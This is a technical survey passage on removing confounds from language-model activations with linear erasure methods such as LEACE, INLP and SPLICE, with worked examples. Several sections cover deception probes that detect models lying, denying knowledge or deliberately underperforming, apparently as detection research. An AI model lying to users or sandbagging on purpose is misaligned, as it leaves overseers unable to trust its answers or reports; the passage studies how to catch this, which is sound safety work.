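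Many transformations equalize the means. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It whitens the activations, projects out the directions that covary with the confound, and reverses the whitening. For a two-valued confound, with s = m₊ − m₋ and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, this simplifies to

x′ = x − s × sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

The vector Σ⁻¹s is the LDA direction from the previous section. LEACE measures the confound with LDA and subtracts the result along the difference in means. Mean projection uses the difference in means for both steps, so it also subtracts parts of other features that overlap with s.

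Suppose an activation is a × (1, 0) + f × (3, 1), where f is +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the confound a. In both methods, s points along (1, 0). Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving f × (0, 1). The mean squared change is 10. LEACE subtracts x₁ − 3x₂, which equals a, from the first coordinate, leaving f × (3, 1). The mean squared change is 1.

Without regularization, a probe makes the same predictions under both methods, because both allow exactly the weight vectors with w·s = 0. With an L2 penalty, the predictions can differ, because f keeps its full size under LEACE and the probe can use it with a smaller weight, which incurs less penalty.

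The choice of method matters much more when the edited activations go back into the network. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. In a related test on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and classifiers still beat majority guessing.

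### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers convex losses such as logistic loss, but not accuracy. Suppose that for one value of the confound a coordinate is −1 in two thirds of examples and +2 in the rest, and that for the other value it is always 0. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can't use the coordinate to predict the confound. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 classifies 83% of examples correctly if the two values are equally common. This is why Haghighatkhah and colleagues can construct datasets with outliers where mean projection works poorly, even though it satisfies the theorem. They propose using a multidimensional median instead, but finding it takes a lot of computation when there are many coordinates.

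Projection also leaves nonlinear traces of the confound. In the word-vector experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 81.6% after mean projection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove these traces by projecting along the gradients of nonlinear classifiers. A linear probe can't use purely nonlinear traces, so they matter more for nonlinear detectors.

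None of these methods affects a confound that nobody has labelled. If answer length and topic both correlate with the label, a probe fitted after removing length can put more weight on topic. The guarantee holds only for the data used to estimate the means, and a new domain may encode the same confound along a different direction.

### Effects of removing a confound

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then measured how well a logistic classifier predicted each person's profession. They calculated the gender gap as the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognized the profession correctly.

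| | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The last row shows the procedure from the start of this section, with most of the improvement gone. This is possibly because LEACE equalized the average activations of men and women over the whole dataset but not within each profession, and a refitted classifier can use the remaining differences. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced their within-class refinement for this reason: gender may still be readable among nurses even when it isn't in the dataset as a whole.

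*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) removed topic as a confound from steering vectors rather than probes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its text toward a concept. The experiment built vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the overall mean activation from each concept's mean, first with natural topic proportions and then with about 90% of examples from one topic cluster. The skew reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction, estimated from topic labels, raised it to 0.583. A related method that needs concept labels but not topic labels reached 0.543.

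The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the vector from the label-free method had 0.071. The scores are better evidence than the cosines, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines poorly predict how probes transfer.

Kumar tested whether deception probes merely detect the model's uncertainty. He decoded next-token predictions from the probe's layer and computed their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. He then removed the variation in the activations that correlates with entropy. Across four Gemma 3 models and three datasets, this lowered AUROC by at most 0.0038, and every probe's AUROC stayed at 0.97 or above.

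This null result rules out entropy as the only signal, since removing it would otherwise have left the probes at chance. It doesn't show whether removing entropy helps on new data, because the scores come from the same datasets the probes were trained on. It might help, because in the 4B model, deceptive answers had higher entropy than honest ones on factual questions but lower entropy where the model contradicted its own beliefs. A probe that learned to use entropy on one dataset would therefore be pushed toward wrong answers on the other.

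Experiments that project out a confound need a control that removes other directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP beat mean projection on a word-similarity benchmark and on some tests of gender associations. Adding random projections to mean projection produced the same improvements, so INLP's advantage came from removing more dimensions, not more gender information. For a probe on thousands of coordinates, one random direction is a weak control because it accounts for almost none of the variance. A direction with about as much variance as the confound's would be a fairer comparison.

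### Keeping only chosen components

The opposite approach keeps a few directions that seem likely to carry the target concept and discards the rest. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* selects these from the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, each orthogonal to the ones before.

Yoo and Skapars trained every probe on one source dataset, in which Llama 3.1 8B plays roles that involve deception. They averaged the activations over the response, standardized them and computed the top 100 principal components. For each component, a language model read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference should carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and fitted a logistic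 probe on the 19 components that got a 6, the highest rating given, both times.

| | Insider-trading reports | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained probe, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained probe, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained probe, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained probe, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

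The third row gives a ceiling for the judge's performance. It comes from a greedy search that starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples, stopping when the gain is 0.001 or less. The search needed only about 15 components. The judge closed 78% of the gap to this ceiling on insider-trading reports but only 25% on underperformance. On a third dataset, where the model is asked to confirm its insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain.

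Using fewer dimensions doesn't explain the improvement, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the first two datasets. The 81 components that the judge rejected did worse on all three. Ranking components by their weight in the source-trained probe was no better than using the full activations. Ranking them by their weight in a target-trained probe worked on insider-trading reports but scored below chance on underperformance. The below-chance score may be because a component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but with opposite signs.

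The evidence for the judge consists of one large gain and one small one, both in one model with one source dataset. The main comparisons don't show how often 19 random components would do as well. The judge works from descriptions of source examples, so it can reject a component that looks like a surface pattern but can't check whether the component behaves the same way on other data.

Principal components may also mix the concept with the confound. If we standardize the running example, as Yoo and Skapars standardize their activations, its two principal components are the sum and the difference of the core and confound coordinates. A probe on the sum gets the majority groups right and is at chance on the minority groups, while a probe on the difference does the reverse. Keeping both components retains all the original data, so no selection of components isolates the core coordinate.

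### Directions from personas

Researchers can also derive the subspace from data unrelated to the probe's training set. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same ten questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then computed the principal components of these vectors, projected each dataset onto the top three, and trained probes on those three coordinates. They built a second set of components from sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters.

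Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, most probes transferred better than probes trained on raw activations. The gains were largest where those raw-activation probes did poorly, and some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on. The test sets had between 22 and 201 examples, so individual scores are noisy.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on four larger models, using a benchmark of lies that the models themselves had told. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Restricting the probe to the top three persona components lowered the mean on the other datasets to 0.639. A single direction, the average deceptive persona minus the average honest one, reached 0.832, and adding ten personas who deny, lack or state knowledge raised this to 0.916. With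 a single direction, training can set only the sign and scale of the score.

The persona direction had almost no advantage over a raw probe trained on many datasets (0.917 against 0.915) once Al Zami and colleagues left out one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A direction built from sycophantic and non-sycophantic personas, none of them deceptive, did even better there, at 0.936, so the method may be picking up something broader than deception. The 0.916 reached by the direction that includes the ten new personas does not seem to be luck, since directions built from random groupings of other personas rarely exceeded 0.828. But about one in six random additions of personas improved the average AUROC as much as the ten new ones did.

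The most independent test was a lie-detection competition with different models, where the persona direction averaged 0.705 over eight datasets and an ordinary supervised probe scored 0.784. Good rankings also didn't guarantee a usable detector. The persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies when the cutoff for each dataset was set to flag 1% of its honest answers.

### Separating knowledge from wording

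The persona direction's high AUROC on the denied-knowledge dataset (0.912) is not evidence that the direction detects lying. Nearly every lie in the dataset is a statement like "I do not know the answer", while most honest answers claim knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% exceeded 0.926.

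They then compared only lies and honest denials with the same wording, and built a second direction to tell them apart. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same denial. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They built it without using any lies that the model chose to tell, and because the replies are identical, they can't separate the two sets.

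| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction's lead over a raw probe on other datasets | +0.184 | −0.106 | +0.094 | +0.175 |
| Best persona direction, same wording | 0.721 | 0.550 | 0.784 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction, same wording | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed, same wording | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |

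The knowledge direction clearly beats the random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly beats them on Qwen. It doesn't beat them on Gemma, although that test has only 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence. On Llama, a supervised probe at the same layer scored about the same, 0.779. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the test controls for wording but not for topic.

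Al Zami and colleagues also combined the two methods, restricting the probe to a knowledge direction and projecting a wording direction out of it. They estimated the wording direction as the average activation for denials minus the average for assertions. On replies with the same wording, removing it barely changed the AUROC, from 0.793 to 0.792. On the full dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so the good score there had depended on recognizing denials. Projection did not produce a better detector, but it showed that the same-wording result was the one to trust.

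### What each approach assumes

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines four properties of an ideal subspace for a concept, which make the assumptions easier to compare. The subspace should hold all the information about the concept (encapsulation) and no other information (containment). What remains after removing the subspace should hold no information about the concept (erasure) and keep all other information (stability).

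Removing a confound's subspace requires both erasure and stability. Without erasure, the probe can still use the confound, and without stability, the removal may damage the target concept. Restricting the probe to the target concept's subspace requires encapsulation, so that the probe doesn't miss some kinds of lie, and containment, so that the confound is left out.

Removing confound directions also assumes that the researcher has thought of every important confound. Taking one direction out of 4,096 leaves 4,095, enough for a probe to exploit an unlabelled confound and memorize the exceptions to it. A probe restricted to 19 components and trained on a few hundred examples can't memorize many exceptions, and the restriction removes most unlabelled confounds along with everything else outside the subspace. But the researcher has to know which subspace contains the target concept, and on Qwen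 the persona subspace was evidently the wrong one.

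## How projection can remove the target concept too

Projecting out a confound can also remove part of the target concept. This happens when the network represents the two along overlapping directions, even if the confound's direction is measured perfectly. It can also happen when the directions are separate, if the researcher estimates the confound's direction from data in which the confound and target labels are correlated. A better estimate fixes only the second problem.

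### Overlapping directions

Let u be the unit vector along which activations change with the target concept, v the unit vector for the confound, and c the cosine of the angle between them. Removing v by orthogonal projection leaves 1 − c² of u's squared length, which is 75% when c is 0.5, 19% when c is 0.9, and nothing when c is 1 or −1.

A refitted probe can increase its weights to compensate for a smaller signal, so how much accuracy it loses depends on the noise. Suppose the target moves activations by 1 in either direction and the cosine between the target and confound directions is 0.9, so projection leaves a shift of 0.44. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the remaining shift is more than four standard deviations and the probe makes almost no mistakes. If the standard deviation is 0.5, accuracy is 81%, compared with 98% for a probe that could use the full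 shift in data without the confound.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows the extreme case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed 16 features into four hidden coordinates, with two of the features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction lowered the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.499, but also raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Using LEACE instead raised A's error almost as much, to 0.044. Always outputting zero would give an error of about 0.041, so the model had lost A as well.

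Opposite pairs also appeared when Samanta and colleagues let the network learn its own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% under the setting that most reduced how often they occurred together. That setting also changed how common the features were, so co-occurrence may not be the only cause. It isn't known how often a language model stores a target concept and its confounds this way.

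### Correlated labels

In the running example the true directions are orthogonal, since the core coordinate depends only on the label and the other coordinate only on the confound. But the direction estimated for the confound in the previous section is

(0.8, 5) = (0, 5) + 0.8 × (1, 0),

which is the confound plus 0.8 of the target. LEACE, which measures the confound with an LDA direction and subtracts the result along the difference in means, then works out as follows:

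1. The coordinates have variances of 1.01 and 25.25 and a covariance of 4, so the LDA direction Σ⁻¹s for s = (0.8, 5) is proportional to (0.2, 1.85).
2. Rescaling this so that it gives 1 when applied to s yields g = (0.021, 0.197). LEACE replaces each activation x with x − (g·x)s.
3. The covariance with the label was (1, 4), and g·(1, 4) = 0.808. After the edit it is (1 − 0.808 × 0.8, 4 − 0.808 × 5), or about (0.35, −0.04).

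Projection leaves the core coordinate with about 35% of its original covariance with the label. Without the small noise, exactly 1 − ρ² = 36% would remain.

The refitted probe is damaged differently, because it can only use weights with w·s = 0. Here that means 0.8w₁ + 5w₂ = 0, so any positive weight on the core coordinate requires a negative weight on the confound. With two coordinates, this leaves only one direction, (0.987, −0.158). A typical example with label +1 scores 0.987 − 0.79 = 0.20 if a = +1 and 0.987 + 0.79 = 1.78 if a = −1, so the former majority groups now have the smaller margin. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the probe classifies about 94% of the examples in those groups correctly and nearly all of the minority examples.

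The probe uses the confound in reverse because LEACE forces the average score to be the same for both confound values. An accurate probe would give examples with a = +1 a higher average score, since 90% of them are positive, compared with 10% of those with a = −1. The only way to equalize the averages is to subtract something from the score of every example with a = +1.

The table gives the majority groups' accuracy for different correlations in the data used to estimate the confound's direction. The core weight is scaled to 1, and the last column uses the noisier core coordinate from earlier sections.

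| Correlation in estimation data | Probe weights after removal | Accuracy, core noise variance 0.01 | Accuracy, core noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 100% | 92% |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.10) | 100% | 76% |
| 0.8 | (1, −0.16) | 94% | 61% |
| 0.9 | (1, −0.18) | 77% | 56% |

Removing the confound hurts the probe only slightly when the target is easy to read, but badly when the target is noisy. If the confound and label agree in every example, a typical example scores zero after removal, so the probe can use only noise.

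Correlated labels can also make separate directions appear to overlap. The difference in means is (1, 4) for the target and (0.8, 5) for the confound, with a cosine of 0.996, although the true directions are orthogonal. A high cosine between two estimated directions is evidence of real overlap only if the labels were independent in the data used to estimate them.

### Why complete removal conflicts with the target

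Other methods with the same guarantee as *LEACE* have this problem too, because they must all map the estimated direction, here (0.8, 5), to zero. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if the labels are correlated, an edit with this guarantee must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the confound readable among examples with the same label.

In the running example, suppose an edit makes the average activation the same for both confound values within each label, and call these averages m₊ for positive examples and m₋ for negative ones. The overall average is then 0.9m₊ + 0.1m₋ for a = +1 and 0.1m₊ + 0.9m₋ for a = −1, a difference of 0.8(m₊ − m₋). Removing the confound completely requires this difference to be zero, so m₊ must equal m₋, and then a linear probe can't read the target either.

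He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA portraits, using four image models. In all four, the attribute LEACE was meant to remove was still detectable among pictures with the same target label. The gap between detectability within a target label and the usual measure across all pictures grew with the correlation between the attributes.

### What a classifier for the confound learns

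Nullspace projection removes the weight vector of a classifier trained to predict the confound, so it works as intended only if that classifier uses only the confound's features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the classifier can also use the target's features, even under ideal conditions. They assume that target and confound occupy separate coordinates and that the confound's coordinates alone predict it perfectly, so the classifier gains no accuracy by using the target.

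A max-margin classifier will still use the target if the target's coordinates separate the two confound values among the examples nearest its boundary. Adding a little weight on the target moves those examples away from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough change leaves them outside the new margin. In the running example, the nearest examples will usually come from the majority groups, which make up 90% of the data and in which the core coordinate agrees with the confound.

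Their main theorem shows that removing a slanted direction by nullspace projection mixes the target and the confound, and that later rounds can't undo this. If we remove (0.8, 5) from the running example by orthogonal projection, the new first coordinate is 0.975 times the core coordinate minus 0.156 times the confound. A probe that read only the core coordinate would therefore start using the confound if it isn't refit. Each further round also shrinks the activations unless its direction has already been removed, so enough rounds can remove everything.

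To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with a single confound value, so that they wouldn't use the confound. Removing the confound should leave these classifiers unchanged. They used three real text datasets and a synthetic one, and varied how often the label and the confound agreed in the data used for the removal.

- On MultiNLI, with negation words as the confound, the classifier ended up guessing at every level of agreement above 50%.
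- On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the confound, accuracy fell below 60% at every level above 50%.
- On the synthetic data, where the task was to detect number words and the confound was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50% at every level, and it fell faster when the agreement was higher.

Stopping as soon as accuracy dropped wouldn't have solved the problem. On the synthetic data with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal, so the classifier had come to rely more on the confound.

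Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier fixed during these removals, whereas a probe is normally refitted afterwards. Refitting can't recover a direction that has been removed, but it can correct for some of the mixing, so the figures probably overstate the damage in the first few rounds. Their results also undermine a common test of whether a network uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see whether performance drops. In their experiments, performance dropped even though the classifiers didn't use the concept.

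### When the network learns the correlation

If the network itself trains on data in which the target and the confound are correlated, it may represent them along similar directions. Singh (2026) looked for this in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. As the share of training examples with this shortcut rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

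Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and another for the shortcut, then measured the absolute cosine between their weight vectors. In a comparison of training methods at 99%, the cosine was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. When the shortcut was instead a speaker label in front of each review, the cosine was below 0.01 in both models and accuracy fell less. Singh concludes that the damage is greater when the probes are more aligned, and that a confound does less harm when the model stores it separately.

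The evidence for this is thin. Singh plots the cosine during training only for the 99% setting, so the plots can't show how alignment changes as the shortcut becomes more common. In those plots, the cosine for the speaker label is in about the same range as the cosine for word overlap, a MultiNLI shortcut that Singh counts as harmful. Penalizing the alignment raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points in each of four experiments, an odd coincidence that makes replication more important. Half of the examples in the probe data had the shortcut, so the labels may also have been correlated there, which can raise the cosine even when the directions in the network are separate.

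### Estimating the direction on balanced data

The simplest remedy for correlated labels is to remove the correlation from the data used to estimate the confound's direction, for instance by weighting the four groups equally, as in the previous section. The balance doesn't have to be perfect. With the noisy core coordinate, accuracy on the majority groups is 90% if a correlation of 0.1 remains and 92% if the balance is perfect.

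Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on the small groups. With 1,000 examples, 500 for each confound value, the weighted average for each value is only as precise as a plain average of 180 examples, so its standard error is 1.7 times as large. If a group is empty, the researcher needs other texts. Pairs that differ only in the confound are ideal, because subtracting their activations cancels everything else. Kumar and colleagues suggest using such pairs to train the classifier as an alternative to projection, but warn that the result depends on how varied the pairs are.

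A modified version of LEACE by He and colleagues achieves a similar result. It uses a single projection to remove the difference between the confound's values within each label. In the running example, that difference is along (0, 5) for both labels, so the projection leaves the core coordinate unchanged. On chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, this version recovered most of the performance that linear probes had lost under LEACE, while keeping the tube about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Fitting it requires labels for both the target and the confound, and examples of all four combinations.

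*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for separating the target and confound directions without balancing. The method fits a classifier for each at the same time and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. The paper reports better results than earlier removal methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The method gives up the guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the confound. This is reasonable, because the core coordinate in the running example also predicts the confound and should be kept. However, assuming orthogonal directions is a poor choice when the network's own directions overlap.

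### Oblique projection

Balanced data will give an accurate estimate of the confound's direction v, but if v overlaps with the target's direction u, removing v by orthogonal projection still shortens u. An oblique projection can remove v and leave u unchanged unless the two directions are the same or opposite. However, Samanta and colleagues prove that it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between u and v.

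| Cosine between target and confound | Squared length of target after orthogonal removal | Smallest possible stretch in an oblique projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |

The stretch amplifies noise along with the signal, so the projection can't recover accuracy lost to the overlap. Limiting the stretch prevents exact separation of the target from the confound. If the cosine between their directions is 0.99 and no vector may be stretched by more than a factor of 2, removing the confound completely must change the target's direction vector by at least 72% of its length.

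Any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions when the probe is refitted without regularization. The previous section showed this for mean projection and LEACE, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves it in general. With an L2 penalty, an oblique projection can still help.

### Preserving the covariance with the target

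The same paper introduces SPLICE, an oblique projection that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the confound while leaving the covariance between the activations and the target label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, it changes the activations least.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on BERT activations for biographies, where the target was whether the person was a professor and the confound was gender. They also tested it on activations for toxic and harmless comments in three languages. They varied the correlation between target and confound in the training data, refitted a classifier with an L2 penalty, and tested the classifier on data without the correlation. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLICE outperformed LEACE in overall and worst-group accuracy.

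They also edited the last layer of Llama models as the models completed sentences about people's jobs. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep facts, such as waitresses being women. Each figure below is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a job's stereotype or fact score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
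|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE in both models. In Llama 2, SPLICE raised that influence well above the original level, so preserving the covariance doesn't preserve the model's behaviour.

The main objection to SPLICE is that the covariance it preserves may come from the confound. In the running example, the features' covariance with the label is (1, 4), and the 4 exists only because the confound agrees with the label in 90% of examples. SPLICE has to preserve this covariance while removing the covariance with the confound, (0.8, 5). The only projection that does both moves a typical majority example from (1, 5) to about (0.6, 2.2) and a minority example from (1, −5) to (5, 20). An unregularized probe fitted to the result makes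 the same predictions as one fitted after LEACE, with 94% accuracy in the majority groups. The theorem by He and colleagues applies here too, since SPLICE removes the confound completely and keeps a signal for the target.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps, that SPLICE can distort activations, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. For a probe, it is better to try balancing the estimate first. SPLICE makes more sense when the edited activations go back into the network or the penalty on the weights is strong.

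### Checking whether the target survived

The useful checks after projection concern the target concept. Showing that a linear classifier can no longer predict the confound isn't enough, because, as He et al. point out, LEACE guarantees this on the data used to fit it.

The most direct check is accuracy within each confound value, separately for positive and negative examples, before and after removal. It should use the same threshold for both confound values, because AUROC within one value can hide the problem. With the noisy core coordinate, a core-only probe and the probe fitted after LEACE both have an AUROC of 0.98 within each confound value. But the AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.65 when positive examples with a = +1 are ranked against negative examples with a = −1.

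Fitting a new probe on examples with a single confound value helps identify the cause. In the running example, this probe is about as accurate after LEACE as before (92% with the noisy core coordinate), because the target is still there but tied to the confound. In the overlapping-directions example, with a cosine of 0.9 and the larger noise, accuracy falls from 98% to 81%. A large drop therefore suggests that the projection removed information about the target, and that changing the threshold or balancing the probe's training data won't restore it.

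The previous section recommended control directions with about as much variance as the confound's direction. Removing these shows how much the target would suffer from losing any direction of that size. The researcher can draw random combinations of principal components, keep those that match, and repeat the whole procedure with each. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random directions to calculate how often chance alone would match the effect of removing a probe's direction. It also reports that, in small networks trained on parity and bracket-matching tasks, removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 19% to 69%, while removing random directions matched for energy (the squared length removed) lowered it by less than 0.01%. If removing a confound hurts the target far more than removing matched random directions does, the estimated confound direction probably contains the target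 too.

The last check is the sign of the probe's remaining dependence on the confound. This dependence is the average score at a = +1 minus the average at a = −1 among examples with the same label, divided by the gap between positive and negative examples with the same confound value. It is 0 for the core-only probe, +20 for the difference in means and −0.8 for the probe fitted after LEACE. A negative value means that the removal has overcorrected. Worst-group accuracy also reveals overcorrection, but only if it covers all four groups. Kumar and colleagues propose a score that compares minority-group accuracy with that of a classifier free of the confound. This score would be practically zero for the LEACE probe in the original running example, because all the errors are in the majority groups.
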